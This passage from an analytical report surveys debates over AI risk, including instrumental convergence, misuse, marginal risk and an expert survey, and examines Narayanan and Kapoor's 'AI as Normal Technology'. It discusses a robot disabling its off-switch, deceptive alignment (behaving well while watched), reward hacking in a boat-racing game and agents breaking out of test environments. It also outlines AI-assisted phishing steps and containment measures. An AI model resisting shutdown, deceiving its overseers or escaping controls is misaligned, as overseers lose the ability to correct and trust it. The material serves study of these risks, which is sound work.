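Russell put this example to LeCun in a public Facebook exchange soon after the article appeared. LeCun replied that designers would have to be very foolish to build such a machine without safeguards in its objective, or without a way to add more later. In the example, a safeguard could be a penalty *c* for touching the switch. Disabling the switch is then worth 1 − *c* to the robot and leaving it alone is still worth 1 − *p*, so the robot leaves it alone if *c* is larger than *p*, the chance of a shutdown.

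LeCun's remedy works where designers know what to penalise, but Russell worries about what they leave out. In a comment that MIRI reproduces, he observes that a system that optimises some variables will often push any that its objective omits to extreme values. If a driverless taxi's only objective is a short journey, nothing in that objective stops it from making the passenger sick or hitting pedestrians. Designers will think of the pedestrians, but they would have to anticipate far more for a system that acts across a whole economy.

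LeCun accepts that machines can be agents with objectives. In a 2022 paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", he proposed a system that predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses the sequence that minimises a cost function, part of which its designers fix in advance. He doubts that such a machine would seek dominance, but this depends on its designers getting the cost function right. Because this is a prediction about engineering, the behaviour of elephants is little evidence for or against it.

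Instrumental convergence also has limits, because it describes what would help an agent reach its goal, and that is not always worth the effort. Bostrom, writing about a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi, says only that it would have reason to gather unlimited resources "in many situations". A robot with a small errand will usually do better to just run it than to take over the building first, and a system that can't plan that far ahead won't consider a takeover. So the thesis refutes the claim that a machine must want power for its own sake to be dangerous, but it doesn't show how likely dangerous machines are.

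Pinker did consider that an AI without ill will might destroy people as collateral damage while pursuing a goal they had given it. He thought this scenario required two absurd assumptions. The first was that humans would be gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The second was that the AI would be brilliant enough to rewire brains, yet too stupid to understand what people meant by their instructions. His objection to the first assumption is a version of the argument that people will not give AI power.

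The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied to both in his *Review of Steven Pinker’s Enlightenment Now*. He finds the point about stupidity hard to reconcile with Pinker's insistence that intelligence and motives are separate. If they are separate, great intelligence could serve an aim that looks insane to us, as human intelligence often has. A machine might understand exactly what its owner meant and still do whatever its training had rewarded. As for human good sense, Aaronson points out that people invented nuclear weapons for reasons that seemed morally impeccable at the time. He adds that a dangerous program would be harder to stop from spreading than those weapons, because anyone can copy code.

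Pinker also argued that physical limits would hold an AI back, since even a brilliant plan may need a chip factory, raw materials and human cooperation. Aaronson imagines a mammoth reasoning this way about the first humans, who were clever but small and slow, and the mammoth would have been right in the short term.

A year after the book, in *Enlightenment Wars*, Pinker wrote that AI "is a tool, which serves at our pleasure". In support, he reported that many experts believed deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had reached its limits. He expected later systems to represent human goals more explicitly, and thought that a system too opaque for people to correct would not be truly intelligent. This forecast has held up badly. His example of a network's limits was a translation system that could not paraphrase a sentence or answer questions about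 it, but neural networks now do both routinely. Companies build their agents on such networks, whose inner workings researchers still only partly understand. A machine can also be dangerous without meeting Pinker's standard of true intelligence.

### From doubt about machines to fear of people

Pinker doubted that AI agents were a threat, but he also played down terrorists and hackers, which suggests that doubt about AI agents does not naturally produce fear of misuse. His essay opens by listing "teenagers who will brew a genocidal virus" and robots that will enslave us among the menaces that alarmists had recently added to their list.

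In *Enlightenment now*, Pinker (2018) argues that the danger from cyber and biological weapons depends on a series of proportions. Only some people want to commit mass murder, only some of those can make an effective weapon, only some of their schemes will succeed, and only some of the successes would end civilisation instead of causing a disaster "after which life goes on".

Multiplying small fractions gives a very small one. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million wants mass murder and that one in 10,000 of those has the skill. Among 8 billion people, 8,000 would have the wish, and on average fewer than one would also have the skill. But AI could raise that number even if no more people wanted mass murder. If it gave the necessary skill to one in 100 of the 8,000, there would be 80 people with both. Pinker's last fraction also sets a high bar, since a pandemic that killed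 100 million people might well leave civilisation standing.

Pinker thought that fear of misuse could do damage. He writes that the nuclear powers refuse to promise not to strike first partly because they want to keep nuclear weapons as an answer to bioterror and cyberattacks. He would rather people spent their limited attention on climate change and nuclear war. He wrote about AI again in letters in 2026, but in 2018 he was sceptical about most other technological catastrophes as well as about AI agents.

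Zador and LeCun expected misuse, and wrote that people will almost certainly turn AI into weapons. At worst, they thought, armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war, but the robots would stay under human command and "we will have only ourselves to blame". For that to be true, LeCun's safeguards would have to hold during a war, when each side has a reason to loosen them. Zador and LeCun listed misuse alongside economic disruption, failures in life-critical applications and unforeseen risks, without ranking it first, and said that all of these were more worrying than an accidental takeover.

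Andreessen comes closest to arguing by elimination. He considers five fears about AI and rejects four: that it will kill everyone, ruin society with hate speech and misinformation, take all the jobs, and cause crippling inequality. He accepts the fifth, that it will help bad people do bad things. In rejecting the fears about jobs and inequality, he addresses systemic risk, which many people who reason this way overlook. He says, for example, that the owners of AI will not keep its benefits to themselves, because they can earn more by selling it to everyone. But he gives no estimate of the danger he accepts. He calls the fear of misuse close to a tautology, since people have always been able to use tools for good or ill.

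His remedies are correspondingly modest. He points out that hacking the Pentagon, robbing a bank and making a bioweapon are already crimes, and he knows of no proposed bad use of AI that isn't. The police and the armed forces, he adds, can also use AI for defence. Both points are sensible for ordinary crime, because society can survive some failures and punish the offenders later. They are weaker if a single successful attack would be a catastrophe. Defence may also be slower than attack. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but making and distributing a new vaccine takes months.

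Andreessen calls China achieving global dominance in AI the "single greatest risk of AI". He believes that the Chinese government wants AI for authoritarian control of its population and intends to spread that system abroad. A government that deliberately oppresses people with AI is misusing it, so Andreessen does rank misuse first, with a state as the main culprit. His remedy of enforcing existing law wouldn't restrain such a government, because it writes its own laws. He wants the West to develop AI and drive it into the economy as fast as possible.

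People who worry about misalignment think such a race is one of the most likely ways for someone to build a dangerous system. Andreessen has ruled out misalignment, so he does not see this risk in the race. He also accuses many people who warn about AI of doing it for money, though his own firm invests in the companies that build it.

### Misuse as a subject of its own

The best-known early study of misuse came from people who did not share these doubts. Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 other researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in February 2018, the same month as *Enlightenment Now*. Several of them worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, or at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In his essay, Pinker lists both among the institutes that rich donors had funded to discover new threats.

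Brundage and his co-authors considered digital, physical and political attacks using AI that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. They expected AI to make familiar attacks cheaper and some new ones possible. They also expected it to change the typical attack, for instance by letting attackers choose targets more precisely and hide their identity better.

A criminal who wants people's passwords can send one crude email to a million addresses, or can study a single victim and write her a convincing one. The convincing email succeeds more often but takes hours of work. If AI does the research and the writing, the criminal can send a million convincing emails.

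"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" also describes a hypothetical assassination. An attacker hides a bomb in a cleaning robot of the same model that a finance ministry uses. The robot mixes with the ministry's own machines, cleans as they do, and explodes when it recognises the minister. The attack requires a machine that can operate on its own without arousing suspicion, so anyone who doubts that machines will ever manage that should also be less afraid of the attack.

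Brundage and his co-authors left out threats that arise between people with no ill intent, such as competing developers neglecting safety in a race, though they called such threats real and urgent. They could study misuse without assuming anything about what machines want or claiming that misuse was the greatest danger.

### What AI adds

Such studies invite the reply that criminals managed before AI and will manage without it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this reply precise in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They were writing about general-purpose models whose weights anyone can download, and they asked about marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with other technology. Their framework has six steps:

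1. Say who would do what harm, and how.
2. Work out how large the risk is without the model.
3. Check which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk in spite of them.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied the idea of marginal risk to earlier research on several kinds of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons. They found that the research was not good enough to show how much risk open models add. To measure marginal risk, a researcher has to show more than that a chatbot will explain something alarming about a virus, which is easy. The researcher also has to find out whether a library or search engine would have been just as helpful.

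For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) at the RAND Corporation had teams play attackers planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a chatbot. Experts then judged how workable the plans were, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to ban the release of an AI model that is good at biology. If misuse is the only danger, the ban can prevent only the attacks that the model would make possible. If 10 of 1,000 would-be attackers would succeed with textbooks and a search engine, and 11 would succeed if they also had the model, the ban would prevent one attack and deprive everyone else of the model. The government would probably do better to make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers, which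 could hinder all 11. If the model instead raised the number of successful attackers to 60, the ban would prevent 50 attacks and the case for it would be much stronger.

If misuse is the only danger, the case for restricting AI depends on its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the harm people could already do with tools such as a search engine. A government that also fears misalignment has another reason to be careful. The comparison with a search engine does not remove that reason, because a search engine does not act against its user's intent over many steps. People who think of AI as a tool lack this second reason, which helps explain why they often oppose restrictions even though they take misuse seriously.

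The result of the comparison depends on the baseline. If each new model raises attackers' chances by a fifth, none looks alarming compared with the one before, but after ten models the chances are about six times as high as at the start. Results also go out of date. The RAND teams used chatbots from 2023, and by 2025 several companies could no longer rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

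### A survey of 111 experts

The sceptics in this debate are mostly famous, and their views may not be typical of people who work on AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 1,090 people by email, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Of the 111 who replied (about 10%), roughly two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

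Field based nine statements on objections that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table covers five of the statements and gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each one, along with the average rating in each group.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
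| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

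Respondents who expected AIs to be tools also tended to think that people can always turn AIs off and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Field calls this cluster of beliefs "AI as a controllable tool". Respondents who expected AIs to have a drive for self-preservation tended to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, a cluster he calls "AI as an uncontrollable agent". He found the clusters by correlating answers, not by sorting respondents into two camps, and many people must hold some beliefs from each. Even the industry group, which was the most inclined to see AI as a tool, leaned towards concern about catastrophic risks.

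Field suspects that some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Among those who knew it better, 29% expected AIs to be tools without goals, against 41% of the others. This is weak evidence, because 21% is about two dozen people if everyone answered, and the gap would have closed if three more of them had given that answer. The correlation between knowing the term and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer.

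The causation could also run the other way, since people already worried about AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the study. He also had each respondent read one of four short texts, including one by Russell on alignment, and opinions barely changed. A few paragraphs are a weak test, but the result does not suggest that sceptics only needed the problem explained to them. The low response rate adds uncertainty, because people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

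None of the nine statements mentions misuse, so the survey cannot show how many of those who see AI as a tool rank misuse first. But they also tended to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated, which suggests that many of them are less worried about catastrophe in general, much as Pinker was in 2018. Field also asked respondents to name the main misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One wrote that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another also rejected the focus on rogue AI, but pointed to slow structural harms such as fake news and growing inequality.

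## April 2025: the argument of "AI as Normal Technology"

The fullest case for the outlook that Field calls "AI as a controllable tool" is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton. Kapoor, then a doctoral candidate there, had helped develop the marginal-risk framework a year earlier.

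Narayanan and Kapoor say little about what machines are or what they want, the main subjects of Searle's, Pinker's and LeCun's arguments. They expect AI's capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, and they accept that leading models have already shown some deception. Their central claim is that people can stop capable AI systems from becoming powerful ones. A more impressive model doesn't refute that claim, so their argument is less likely than the earlier ones to become outdated, but it also depends on how companies and governments behave.

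### Slow spread

New technology reaches the economy in stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and firms and laws slowly adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor think each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades even if researchers invent new methods quickly. Electric power didn't show up in productivity figures until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

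"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where errors are dangerous. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tests used information that would not exist when doctors needed the prediction.

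Slow adoption gives institutions time to deal with accidents and lost jobs, but it does little to protect against criminals, who don't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's May 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, known as the offence-defence balance.

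### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor object to placing animals, people and future AI on a single scale of intelligence, as popular accounts of superintelligence often do. They argue that nobody has a good definition of intelligence that covers different species, let alone a way to measure it. They think what matters is power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. In that sense, modern humans are already superintelligent compared with people who lived before technology.

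"AI as Normal Technology" treats AI as another tool, so it compares a future AI system with people who also have AI, not with unaided people. It expects AI alone to be far ahead in only a few tasks. Chess is one because it rewards fast calculation, and the paper grants that a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. Parts of running a nuclear reactor also require superhuman speed, but engineers give those parts to narrow automatic systems and leave people in charge of the plant.

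"AI as Normal Technology" makes two testable predictions: that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and that AI will not outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The paper argues that people already forecast such events almost as accurately as chance allows. It also finds existing tests of persuasion unconvincing. In one, the AI tried to get people to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without any manipulation.

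The comparison between AI and people who have AI is weak evidence that people will stay in control. People who accept every suggestion from their AI perform exactly as well as it does, so they can match AI at any task while contributing nothing. The chess players did this, and it would be strange to say that they were in control of the game. Staying in control therefore requires something other than matching AI's performance.

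### Where to break the chain

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fear of losing control as a causal chain in which AI systems become more capable, capability brings them power, and power leads to a loss of human control. Since Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to keep growing, they see two places to break the chain, between capability and power or between power and loss of control.

People who fear superintelligence usually doubt that anyone could keep an arbitrarily capable system from gaining power. They therefore work on alignment, so that a powerful system will not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that alignment can be relied on, and are optimistic about keeping power from AI systems instead.

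Suppose an AI system pays a company's bills. Someone who relies on alignment would train the system never to steal, whereas someone who follows Narayanan and Kapoor would give it access to only one account, cap each payment, have a simpler program flag unusual transfers, and make every transfer reversible for a day. If the system tried to steal, it could take only a little, and the company could get the money back within a day.

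Most of these measures come from older branches of engineering. The principle of least privilege, which is to give each user or program only the access its task requires, comes from computer security. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply, and regulators introduced new ones after the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. The list also includes audits before deployment and systems that switch to a safe state when they malfunction.

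"AI as Normal Technology" largely rejects having a person approve every action. Like Branwen, it holds that the person would either approve everything without real scrutiny or make the company lose business to a less careful rival. It predicts that monitoring and automatic limits will be cheaper, and that more and more human jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

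Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies have a business reason to keep AI under control, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that regulation can add incentives where this one is too weak. They admit that companies will always be tempted to let AI carry out larger tasks from start to finish, which makes its work harder to understand and control, but they expect the resulting risks to hold companies back. This is plausible where errors hurt the company itself, but less so where they are rare or harm other people. After AI agents had broken out of test environments, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) returned to the issue at length in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*.

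### Accidents and races

The essay covers five kinds of risk: accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. Narayanan and Kapoor give developers and the companies that deploy AI the main responsibility for accidents, and expect market pressure and safety rules to keep most of them careful. They consider that this could fail if a company were so dominant that its mistake did enormous damage before the market could punish it, for instance if one AI agent controlled almost every consumer device and wiped people's data. They regard that much concentration as a bigger problem than the accident.

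"AI as Normal Technology" argues that an arms race could also make companies careless, as has happened in other industries. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers cut corners on safety when other people bore the cost and customers couldn't tell a safe product from a dangerous one. Regulation that made companies bear the cost ended these races.

Narayanan and Kapoor's modern example is driverless cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe poor safety contributed to both failures. Uber's engineers had switched off the emergency brake, so its case shows both how competition can undermine safety and how the market can punish the result. But the punishment came after a person had died, and learning from failures in this way works for accidents that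 a society can survive.

"AI as Normal Technology" also gives a case where market pressure did not work. Social media companies have competed to make their feeds more compelling, and regulators have been slow to respond, partly because it is very hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm. A car crash is much easier to trace to the manufacturer. According to the paper, some uses of AI will likely resemble cars and others social media.

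Narayanan and Kapoor expect that countries will not race to use AI carelessly, because the country that allows careless use will suffer most of the accidents. They compare this to nuclear power. Governments raced to build nuclear weapons but not to run unsafe reactors, since an accident would mainly have harmed their own people. The comparison works less well for an AI system that can copy itself across borders, a case Narayanan and Kapoor treat as misalignment. They also exclude military AI from their analysis because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics.

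### Why a model cannot recognise a phishing email

Their argument about misuse goes back to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Many AI companies try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has a limit that better training cannot remove, and their main example is phishing, in which a criminal tricks people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. An attack on a large company might go like this:

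1. The attacker scans social media for the company's employees.
2. He picks out people who have revealed something useful, such as a project they are working on.
3. He asks a language model to write each of them an email about an urgent deadline, with a link to click.
4. The link leads to a fake login page, which records the victims' passwords.
5. He uses the passwords to get into their accounts.

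The model only writes the emails, and an honest project manager might ask for the same ones. They are criminal because of the fake page, which the model never sees.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests with identical wording, and 10 of them come from criminals. The model has only the wording to judge by, so it must either help everyone or refuse everyone, including the 990 honest users. A more intelligent model would face the same choice, because the request doesn't contain the information needed to tell the criminals from the others.

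A company could give the model more information, such as a user's private messages or browsing history, so that it could judge the user's intent. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this violates the principle of least privilege and creates a store of personal data for attackers to steal. It would also give AI systems more access and authority to make decisions, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor most want to avoid.

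"AI as Normal Technology" concludes that the main defences belong downstream, where attacks arrive. Email filters can catch suspicious messages, browsers can block malicious sites, and employers can train their staff. These defences work whether a person or a machine wrote the email. Defenders can also use AI themselves. Google, for example, has added language models to its tools for finding flaws in open-source software, so that developers can repair them before criminals exploit them. If companies trained their models to refuse to look for flaws, defenders would lose this help, and determined attackers could still train their own models.

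*AI safety is not a model property* lists several exceptions to the argument. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever the user plans to do with them, so a model should refuse to make them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also review an account's whole history, which reveals far more about a user than a single request does. A reply called *AI safety is sometimes a model property* argues that the best place to intervene varies by case.

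Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a model lacks the context to detect misuse is strongest when a criminal uses AI for separate pieces of work. An agent given the entire job has the list of victims, the email and the fake login page together, which is most of that context. The criminal can still lie about his purpose or divide the job among several agents, but that takes effort and skill. The shift from tools to agents therefore gives developers a better chance of noticing misuse, though it also saves criminals a lot of work.

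Downstream defences protect people only where they are in place. In their Knight First Amendment Institute follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended and at real risk. They say AI may again upset the balance between attackers and defenders, as in the early days of internet worms, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

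### Bioterrorism as an old risk

Narayanan and Kapoor treat biological weapons in much the same way. They say the risk is real and expect terrorists to find some use for language models, just as people in most fields do. But they write that this doesn't make bioterror an AI risk "any more than it is an internet risk", since information about such weapons is already widely available online. A terrorist still has to obtain materials, grow the organism without killing it or infecting himself, and spread it. Restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment hinders him whether or not he has a chatbot.

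This is sensible advice about where to put defences, but a weak reason to take AI-assisted bioterrorism off the list of AI risks. If AI doubled the number of terrorists who succeed, half of the successful attacks would happen because of AI, and they would harm victims just as much even though the method was old. AI may also help with the practical steps, as *AI safety is not a model property* acknowledges.

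Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply the same standard to systemic risks. They describe AI as merely amplifying instabilities that society already has, yet they count the resulting inequality and loss of trust among the risks of AI. If amplifying an old problem is enough to create an AI risk there, it should also be enough when terrorists use AI to cause a pandemic. Excluding such a pandemic affects the ranking, because it is one of the worst forms of misuse that people fear, and the rest of misuse is less alarming.

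### An asteroid, a nuclear war and a paperclip maximiser

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "(by far) the most speculative" of the risks they discuss. They call a risk speculative if we do not know whether it is actually zero but could in principle find out.

Their example is the asteroid 2024 YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Unless someone intervened, whether it would hit was already determined, so the 2% reflected only astronomers' uncertainty about its path. They contrast this with an analyst who puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%. That uncertainty exists mostly because the future is still open, so more observation can't resolve it.

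The asteroid's history fits their description well. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the estimated chance of an Earth impact reached 3.1% on 18 February, fell to 1.5% a day later, and was 0.004% before the end of the month. A small chance of hitting the Moon remained and rose to about 4%. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reports that James Webb Space Telescope observations ruled that out too in February 2026.

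But the example also shows that a speculative risk can be large. The 3.1% was the highest chance of impact NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, and astronomers rightly gave it a lot of attention. If the asteroid had been big enough to end civilisation, few people would have ranked it below an ordinary danger just because the true probability was either 0 or 100%. Calling misalignment speculative describes the kind of uncertainty involved without establishing how likely misalignment is.

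AI also differs from an asteroid in that astronomers can measure an asteroid's path without changing it, and they had years to do so before 2032. Whether misaligned AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on what people do, including whether they limit its power as Narayanan and Kapoor advise. To that extent, the risk resembles that of nuclear war. Some of the most informative evidence may also come only after people give capable systems real power, when it could be too late to use it.

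To show why they doubt that the risk is real, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the paperclip maximiser, a famous thought experiment about an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI works out that power would help, takes over the world and turns everything into paperclips, including what people need to survive. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give such a system that much influence at once, and that it would first have to prove itself in less important work. A robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would then shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone let it run a factory.

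This argument works well for a machine that openly misunderstands its instructions. It fails for one that behaves well because it is being watched and misbehaves once it has enough power, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They note that safety evaluations already look for deception, and argue that better AI also improves detection. Defenders also have an advantage because they can examine the inside of the system, and the downstream defences against criminals would slow down a misaligned AI too.

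This reply depends on detection keeping pace with deception, which is a forecast about research and does not follow from AI being a normal technology. The reply also relies more on outside limits than the paperclip argument seemed to need. If a system can pass its early tests by deceiving people, its record of good behaviour is not a reliable reason to give it more power. Companies would have to keep restricting AI systems that had never caused trouble, while those systems were earning them the most money.

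Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss using reinforcement learning to train an AI system to maximise a single score over a long period, a method known to go wrong. A program trained this way on a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. They expect such agents to be useless in the real world more often than dangerous.

### What the essay ranks

Narayanan and Kapoor never put all five risks in a single order. They single out misalignment as the most speculative, and they write that if AI is normal technology, systemic risks become "far more important than the catastrophic ones", which include misuse. The essay therefore supports worrying more about misuse than about misalignment, but it does not support ranking misuse first, because systemic risks would rank above both.

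"AI as Normal Technology" lists systemic risks that include entrenched discrimination, large job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions, the decline of the free press, concentration of power and mass surveillance. The paper classes all of these as less than catastrophic, but gives them more weight than the catastrophic risks because they arise when people and organisations pursue their own interests with AI, which is certain to happen. The Industrial Revolution brought harsh working conditions, exploitation and political upheaval along with great wealth, without anyone having to misuse the technology.

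The ranking in "AI as Normal Technology" applies if AI is normal technology. In that world, people have kept AI under control, so catastrophes are rare and slower harms dominate. Someone who gives that world a 70% chance also has to consider what would matter most in the other 30% before adopting the ranking.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) draws a related distinction between decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, and accumulative ones, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor want to shift attention in roughly the same direction, away from decisive events. But they think systemic harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, and they point out that her account still relies heavily on people such as cyberattackers, whereas they worry about "the current path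 of capitalism". Narayanan put this more bluntly in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank: "Worry about unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence".

The boundary between systemic risk and misuse is not sharp. A government that uses AI to watch and intimidate its citizens usually knows that it is harming them. Under this report's definitions that is misuse, but Narayanan and Kapoor list mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule as systemic risks. Counting those two as misuse would make misuse look considerably more serious. In their discussion of policy they ignore the boundary and say they are more concerned about people using AI for their own ends, from terrorists to companies whose ordinary business practices increase inequality. Their main concern is therefore human conduct in general, of which the misuse-first ranking covers only the malicious part.

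"AI as Normal Technology" leaves military AI out of its ranking, so it may omit some of the gravest misuse. States have more money, expertise and weapons than terrorists. Zador and LeCun were almost certain that people would turn AI into weapons, and Andreessen feared the Chinese government more than any criminal. Including military AI could move misuse up the ranking, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't say whether it would.

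### Why they refuse to give probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued against using probability estimates to rank these dangers. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does with accidents, but human extinction from AI has no precedent. The second is to calculate from a theory, as a poker player calculates odds from the rules of the game, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI and society. The third is personal judgement, on which experts disagree enormously.

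"AI as Normal Technology" draws its evidence from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another but hardly anyone changed their mind. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Among people with a strong record of forecasting other events, the median was 0.38%.

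Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why we can't rely on forecasters' track records when they predict rare events. Two forecasters predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always knows the true probability. The other is just as good but never gives a number below 1%, and so hugely overstates one-in-a-million dangers.

- Let ε be the floor of 1%, or 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which are a fraction ε of the total.
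- Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a common way to grade forecasts, the better forecaster's average advantage on those events is also of the order of ε. Across all events it is of the order of ε², or 0.0001.
- Luck makes the average score over *N* forecasts vary by about √(0.1/*N*). For the advantage to stand out, this has to be well below ε², so *N* must be of the order of 1/ε⁴.

With ε at 0.01, that is about 100 million forecasts. Nobody will ever make that many, so a forecaster who greatly exaggerates small risks can keep an excellent record.

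The result is convincing, but it applies to any claim about the size of these risks. If a good record cannot confirm that the chance of extinction is 1%, it cannot confirm that the chance is one in a million either. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that the burden of proof lies with people who want governments to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable principle for making laws, but it doesn't help someone judge which danger is greater, and "far more important" still rests on judgement too. Anyone who ranks misuse first faces the same difficulty, because there has never been an AI-assisted pandemic on which to base an estimate.

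### Resilience or nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust probabilities, so they look for policies that do some good whatever AI turns out to be. They call their general approach resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit how many people and organisations can get powerful AI, for example through export controls on chips, licences to build advanced models, and bans on releasing model weights for anyone to download.

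"AI as Normal Technology" argues that nonproliferation would fail and cause harm in the process. The knowledge needed to build capable models has already spread widely, training gets cheaper every year, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. If only a few companies were allowed to build AI, everyone would depend on the same few models, and one flaw could be exploited everywhere, as happened in the 2000s when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows. A leak of one model's weights would then be a shock to a society that had not prepared for it.

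Resilience covers four kinds of measures:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets;
- building up knowledge and skills, for example by funding research on AI risks, requiring developers to be transparent and hiring technical experts into government;
- preparing for particular harms with early warning systems, incident reports and legal protection for whistleblowers;
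- spreading AI and authority over it widely, through open model releases, competition between developers, access for defenders and several regulators instead of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect all of these to help if AI is normal technology. But they acknowledge that spreading AI widely could make a superintelligence harder to control, because so many people would have powerful systems. They see no way to compromise, because people who fear a takeover want only a few closely watched developers, and Narayanan and Kapoor fear what those developers and the governments watching them would do with their power.

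Someone who ranks misuse first has reasons both to support and to oppose restricting open models, which help a hospital find the holes in its own network but also help a criminal break in. In their Knight First Amendment Institute follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor say that freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions can delay criminals by a few months at most. They accept that defenders could use that time. They compare such restrictions to the US government's earlier efforts to control encryption. The government restricted exports of encryption software, opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, and wanted built-in access to private communications. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back, and encryption made online banking and shopping possible. The comparison is imperfect because encryption mainly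 protects its users, while a model that finds software flaws is as useful for attack as for defense.

Governments would also have to do more to build resilience than to impose a ban. They would have to pass laws, fund defences and coordinate many agencies and companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US federal government is not known for doing this well. That weakens their case on misuse, which depends on somebody building the downstream defences.

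Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to proceed cautiously with measures that spread AI widely and to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from how they expect. A government can drop a subsidy or add a regulator later, but it cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

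## 2025: critics, and what both sides agreed would follow from strong AI

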